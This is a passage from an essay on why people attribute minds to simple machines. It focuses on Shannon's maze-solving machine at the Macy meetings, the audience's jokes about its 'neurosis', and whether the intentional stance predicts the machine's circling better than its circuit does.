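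Braitenberg could answer that the experiments are easy because we already suspect that the machine contains a counter. McCarthy made a related point in a note on behaviourism. He argued that someone who tried to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through its behaviour would get nowhere. They would have to guess at a whole structure of memory, arithmetic and control before they could predict anything. The experiments are easy to run once someone has the right idea, but observing the machine doesn't supply that idea.

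His carts show that fleeing is weak evidence about what is inside an animal or machine. They don't show that "fear" is the wrong word for an animal that flees, or that its fear is as simple as two wires. The word can be useful shorthand for a pattern of movement but a bad guide to the mechanism behind it.

### In the Macy room

Shannon's audience used mental words even though, unlike Heider and Simmel's students, they had an explanation of what they were watching. Most of these words can be read as shorthand for mechanical descriptions. Shannon could say exactly what "goal" and "remember" meant in the circuit, and Savage restated his own "psycho" in mechanical terms. We don't need to assume that the people who made the well-known remarks believed the machine had a mind, since none of them went on to treat it as something that might suffer.

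The psychologists' distinction between agency and experience may explain why the speakers joked about some mental words and not others. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people attribute minds along these two separate dimensions. Agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain or fear. The speakers used agency words like "goal" without comment, but their jokes about neurosis and discouragement concerned experience, for which the circuit had no equivalent.

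That pattern is weak evidence because it comes from a handful of remarks. The 33 women who saw living things in the film each wrote their own account, but the five people who joked about the machine's condition heard one another, so their jokes are closer to one observation than to five. Nobody repeated the session with an audience that hadn't heard the explanation, so we can't tell from the edited record whether knowing the circuit made mental words more common, less common or just funnier.

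The experiments don't fill this gap. Heider and Simmel's film showed a fight and an escape, whereas Shannon's board had one moving part. A chatbot uses language, which encourages people to see a mind much more than the finger's movements did. The infant studies are closest to the maze because they concern paths and obstacles, but what one-year-olds expect doesn't explain a statistician's joke. A better test would use the finger machine itself or an animation of it. Half the viewers would learn its rules first, and all of them would predict the finger's next move after someone moved a partition.

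### Predicting the loop

The jokes about the finger's mental condition came when it was circling, or when Shannon described it searching for a goal that wasn't there. This is puzzling because infants stop expecting anything from a ball that moves inefficiently, which might suggest that people would find the finger most like a mind when it ran straight to the contact.

Csibra and Gergely's point about false beliefs offers a possible explanation. If a partition has moved and the finger still follows its old directions, its moves make sense for the old maze but not for the present one. A spectator can still treat the finger as rational by assuming it has an outdated belief about the maze. That assumption even correctly predicts that the finger will go to the square beside the new barrier and try the side that used to be open.

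Treating the machine as a rational agent gives the wrong prediction for the next lap. A rational agent that had struck the barrier and come back to where it started would try something else, but the finger repeats the same lap. Saying that the machine has no memory of having been there before would explain the repetition, but not why it eventually stops circling. To predict that, we have to add that it loses patience after exactly 24 moves, which only describes the counter in other words.

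| Question | Prediction for an agent that wants the contact | Prediction from the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the finger end up, from a visited square in an unchanged maze? | At the contact | At the contact, by the stored route |
| Does it take a shorter way that someone has just opened? | Yes, if it can see or find it | Not while the stored route is open |
| How long does it circle after a partition moves? | About one lap | Until it has made 24 moves |
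| Does it circle for less time if someone repeats the trick? | Probably | No |

The intentional stance therefore added no correct predictions about the loop to those from the circuit account, and it gave the wrong length for the loop. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) describes this as a general problem with robots, since people with mistaken ideas of a robot's mental capacities find it harder to predict what it will do.

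"Neurosis" was no more useful, because Gerard applied it to circling that Shannon was already explaining. A spectator who expected the machine to get "discouraged" would have predicted that it would stop circling, and this would have been right only because Shannon had installed a counter. That expectation comes from experience with people and animals, so the spectator would have predicted the same thing without the counter and been wrong.
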